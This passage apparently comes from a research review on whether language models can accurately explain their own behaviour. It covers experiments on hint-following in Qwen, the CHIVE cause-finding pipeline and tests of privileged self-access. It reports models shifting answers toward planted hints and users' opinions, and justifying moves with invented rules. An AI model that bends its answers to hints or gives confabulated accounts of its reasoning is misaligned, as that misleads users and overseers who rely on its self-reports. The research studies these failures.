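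The effect also extends to behavior the model learns during the same training. Guo and colleagues wrote nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", and trained Qwen on arbitrary answers to them, but provided explanation labels only for real MMLU questions. Qwen then correctly explained the effect of hints on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had learned and 79.8% of new ones. On the new questions it followed the hint, so it had to state which arbitrary option it would otherwise have chosen, which a guess would get right about a quarter of the time. Coupling also persisted when they mixed in more ordinary training data, such as user conversations or unusually warm replies, which changed how Qwen responded to hints.

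A likely reason for coupling is that the model works out its explanation with the same computation that produces its answers. When asked what it would answer without a hint, it could answer the question again as if the hint weren't there and report the result. That result would come from the current parameters, so it would stay up to date as the model changes. Activation patching supports this in part. When the researchers copied activity between questions with the same hint but different effects, the shifts in the answer and in the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 for the original model. But these figures are for the answer with the hint. The explanation has to name the answer without the hint, and for that answer patching produced correlated shifts in only one of the two directions.

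### How accurate the labels have to be

Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling depends on how well the labels agree with the model's current behavior throughout training. They tested this on the hint task by generating new labels at every training step. They varied the share of labels that correctly described the current model and made the rest random wrong answers. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the explanations matched the current model better than they matched the original one. At 60% or below, the explanations matched neither model.

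This experiment measures tolerance for noise more than it separates tracking from copying. The correct labels describe the current model, so a model that only imitated them would also score higher on Self than on Orig. At 60%, the correct label is still the most common one for each question, so a model that always gave the most probable explanation would be right, and the labels don't make the collapse there unavoidable.

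The threshold of about 70% doesn't apply generally. Llama's labels were correct for Qwen only about half the time, yet coupling persisted. The two experiments used different learning rates, which set how far each update moves the parameters. Guo and colleagues used a rate five times higher for the threshold experiment because noisy labels had done little damage at their usual rate.

Other results complicate their hypothesis further, as they acknowledge. Raising the learning rate made the behavior drift much further from the labels, which should have weakened coupling, but the gap between Self and Orig grew because Orig fell faster than Self. The gap also disappeared with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters, unless the adapter's rank, which sets its size, was at least 96. Full fine-tuning produced coupling in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, and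 a rank-128 adapter did so in Qwen3-32B, so the effect isn't peculiar to one model. But a developer can't assume that any given training run will produce it.

### Learning from failures that nobody planted

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew in advance which part of the prompt might matter. CHIVE, the system that Karvonen and colleagues built, has to find it, which it does in four steps:

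1. The target model writes 10 or 30 responses to each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
3. An agent edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behavior now occurs. It usually runs 5 to 15 such experiments.
4. A judge model checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

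The investigation of Gemma's mistake about `randomNum(max, min)` shows why several experiments are necessary. The error occurred in 87% of responses. When the agent removed all the surrounding code, the rate was 93%, so the rest of the program was not the cause. Renaming the parameters `upper` and `lower` reduced the rate only to 57%, but with `a` and `b` the error almost vanished. Even with a comment explaining what the two parameters do, the rate was 73%. The error therefore seems to come from names that suggest the limits of a range, not from the words `max` and `min` in particular.

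Karvonen and colleagues turn experiments into yes-or-no training questions about whether a given edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurs. The answer is yes if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed by at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between. The 28,330 investigations of Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000 and produced 36,824 training questions. They also had Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself, to rule out a stronger investigator as the source of any improvement.

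The table shows how often the models correctly judged whether a planted hint, which the training never used, had changed their answer. The figures are calculated from the error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report. Half of the hints had changed the answer, so a model that always says yes scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same responses without any training on the models:

| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
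|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion on a moral question | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Suggested answer on MMLU | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion on a moral question | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Suggested answer on MMLU | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always answered yes and the larger one rarely did. Some of the larger model's remaining errors come from answering yes too rarely, since it ranked the cases better than its accuracy suggests.

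On new CHIVE questions, including some from simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, both trained models did about as well as Opus. So they learned something general about which edits matter, but mostly no more than a strong outside model could infer from the text. When Karvonen and colleagues added back questions with vaguer causes, the trained models did slightly better than Opus.

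The hint tests also show how training on written explanations failed for Qwen3-8B. The trained model attributed its answer to the user's opinion 84% of the time when the opinion had changed the answer, and 82% of the time when it had made no difference. The model had learned to write explanations that cite something in the prompt, but not to distinguish whether it had affected the answer. For the 397-billion-parameter model, the rates were 61% and 31%, so its explanations depended partly on whether the opinion had changed the answer.

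CHIVE's labels can also go out of date, because its test questions describe the model as it was before training. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model describes its current self. To address this, Karvonen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for drift, as in *Introspective Coupling*. Its ordinary behavior stayed almost the same, so the old labels are still valid for the new model. The penalty did not improve the model's predictions, but it could let a developer train explanations last without changing a finished model's behavior.

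Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus tools that read Gemma's activations, to test whether they helped it predict the effects of edits. None of the tools improved its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The AUROC was 0.814 from the text alone, 0.810 with an activation oracle, 0.808 with a natural language autoencoder and 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Training a model to reproduce such descriptions would therefore give it few examples of causal explanation.

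### Whether a model can describe itself better than an outsider can

Coupling shows that an explanation can depend on the current model. Researchers disagree about whether this dependence gives the model privileged access, meaning an advantage over outsiders trained on the same data.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test. It fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses without first writing those responses. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer that the second character would be "u". It then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and compared the two models' predictions on new datasets. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behavior 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%)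 than Llama predicted it (36.6%). Because each model had the advantage in predicting itself, the results can't be explained by one model being better at the task. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behavior did not close the gap.

They also ran an early version of the comparison between Self and Orig. After training GPT-4o to predict itself, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behavior. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, although it never received labels for the new behavior.

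The advantage disappeared when the models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. CHIVE also found no advantage. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 questions about each model, and neither predicted itself better than the other model did. However, Li and colleagues found an advantage with the same two models in a hint task.

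The experiments ask for different things, which may account for much of the disagreement:

| Study | What the model has to provide | What the outside model knows | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of its own short response | Same training data | 13 to 17 points |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint or follow-up changes its answer | Same training data | None |
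| Li and colleagues | Whether its answer changes without a hint, and to what | Same training data | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes how often a behavior occurs | Same training data | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | An explanation that helps others predict its answers | No training on the model | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |

Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict their own behavior by self-simulation, in which they internally compute the response they would give and then the property in question. This should work for a single word or letter, but not for a long response that a model can't compute before it starts writing. Their models indeed failed to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Self-simulation also fits Li and colleagues' result, because their models had to name the new answer, and CHIVE's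 null result, because its questions concern how often something happens across many long responses. It doesn't explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage with hints, where a model could also simulate its answer.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that their varied questions require more training before a model can benefit from information about itself. The training method may also matter. Karvonen and colleagues used LoRA with rank 64, which is below the rank at which Guo and colleagues first saw coupling in the same Qwen model. But Binder and colleagues trained Llama with LoRA and found an advantage, so this can't be the whole explanation.

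In a weaker test by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations helped simulators more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Part of the difference could come from hidden reasoning that only the first model could read, but the Gemma models don't reason before answering and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. However, the other models hadn't been trained on the first model's behavior, so they may have explained how they would weigh the features themselves. A model trained on that behavior might write equally useful explanations.

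Newer evidence is also mixed. *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, but that performance doesn't transfer easily across models or tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Song and colleagues (2026), who found that models predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their responses are) no better than they predicted other models'.

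Models can do well on some tests of introspection without access to their internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a test in which models learn from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models or better. Singh et al. also redefined the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, and the models' accuracy dropped almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. Experiments on self-explanation therefore need to compare the model with a predictor that sees only the input.

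Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access would not be enough to establish introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own states as such. Self-simulation gives a model an advantage over outsiders without meeting that requirement. The distinction hardly matters for predicting what a model will do, but it matters more for explaining how the model reached an answer, because running a computation again doesn't reveal its steps.

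### Describing the steps of a computation

Models that learn to carry out a computation often can't describe it. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to solve problems without writing any reasoning, then asked the models to explain their answers. One task was a new board game in which each player has one piece on a 4×4 grid and can capture only from certain squares. Both models got better at this game and at chess puzzles, but their explanations did not improve to match. The models often justified moves with invented rules, for example that a special square has to lie between the two pieces.

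Both models learned to play the board game through reinforcement learning, but neither learned to state the correct rules, even though they could write out their reasoning. When asked about the rules, gpt-oss-20b still answered that it didn't know the game.

A correct explanation can also be a lucky guess. In another task, the models had to look up two symbols in a table, combine their numbers by a hidden rule and find the result in a second table. When the rule was addition, a model often stated it correctly after training, but it had guessed addition about as often before it learned the task.

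These experiments used two fairly small models, and the training on chess moves damaged their ability to discuss chess at all. The researchers trained the models only to do the tasks, not to explain them, so explanation training might still help. But the successful explanations in *Introspective Coupling* only had to state which answer the model would give without a hint. Qwen could do that for the nonsense questions without any information about how it arrived at the answer.

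Training a model to describe its steps would require labels for those steps. The table task nearly provides them, because the researchers know which two numbers the model must look up and how it must combine them. For chess, they can check whether a move is good, but they don't know which steps led the model to it.
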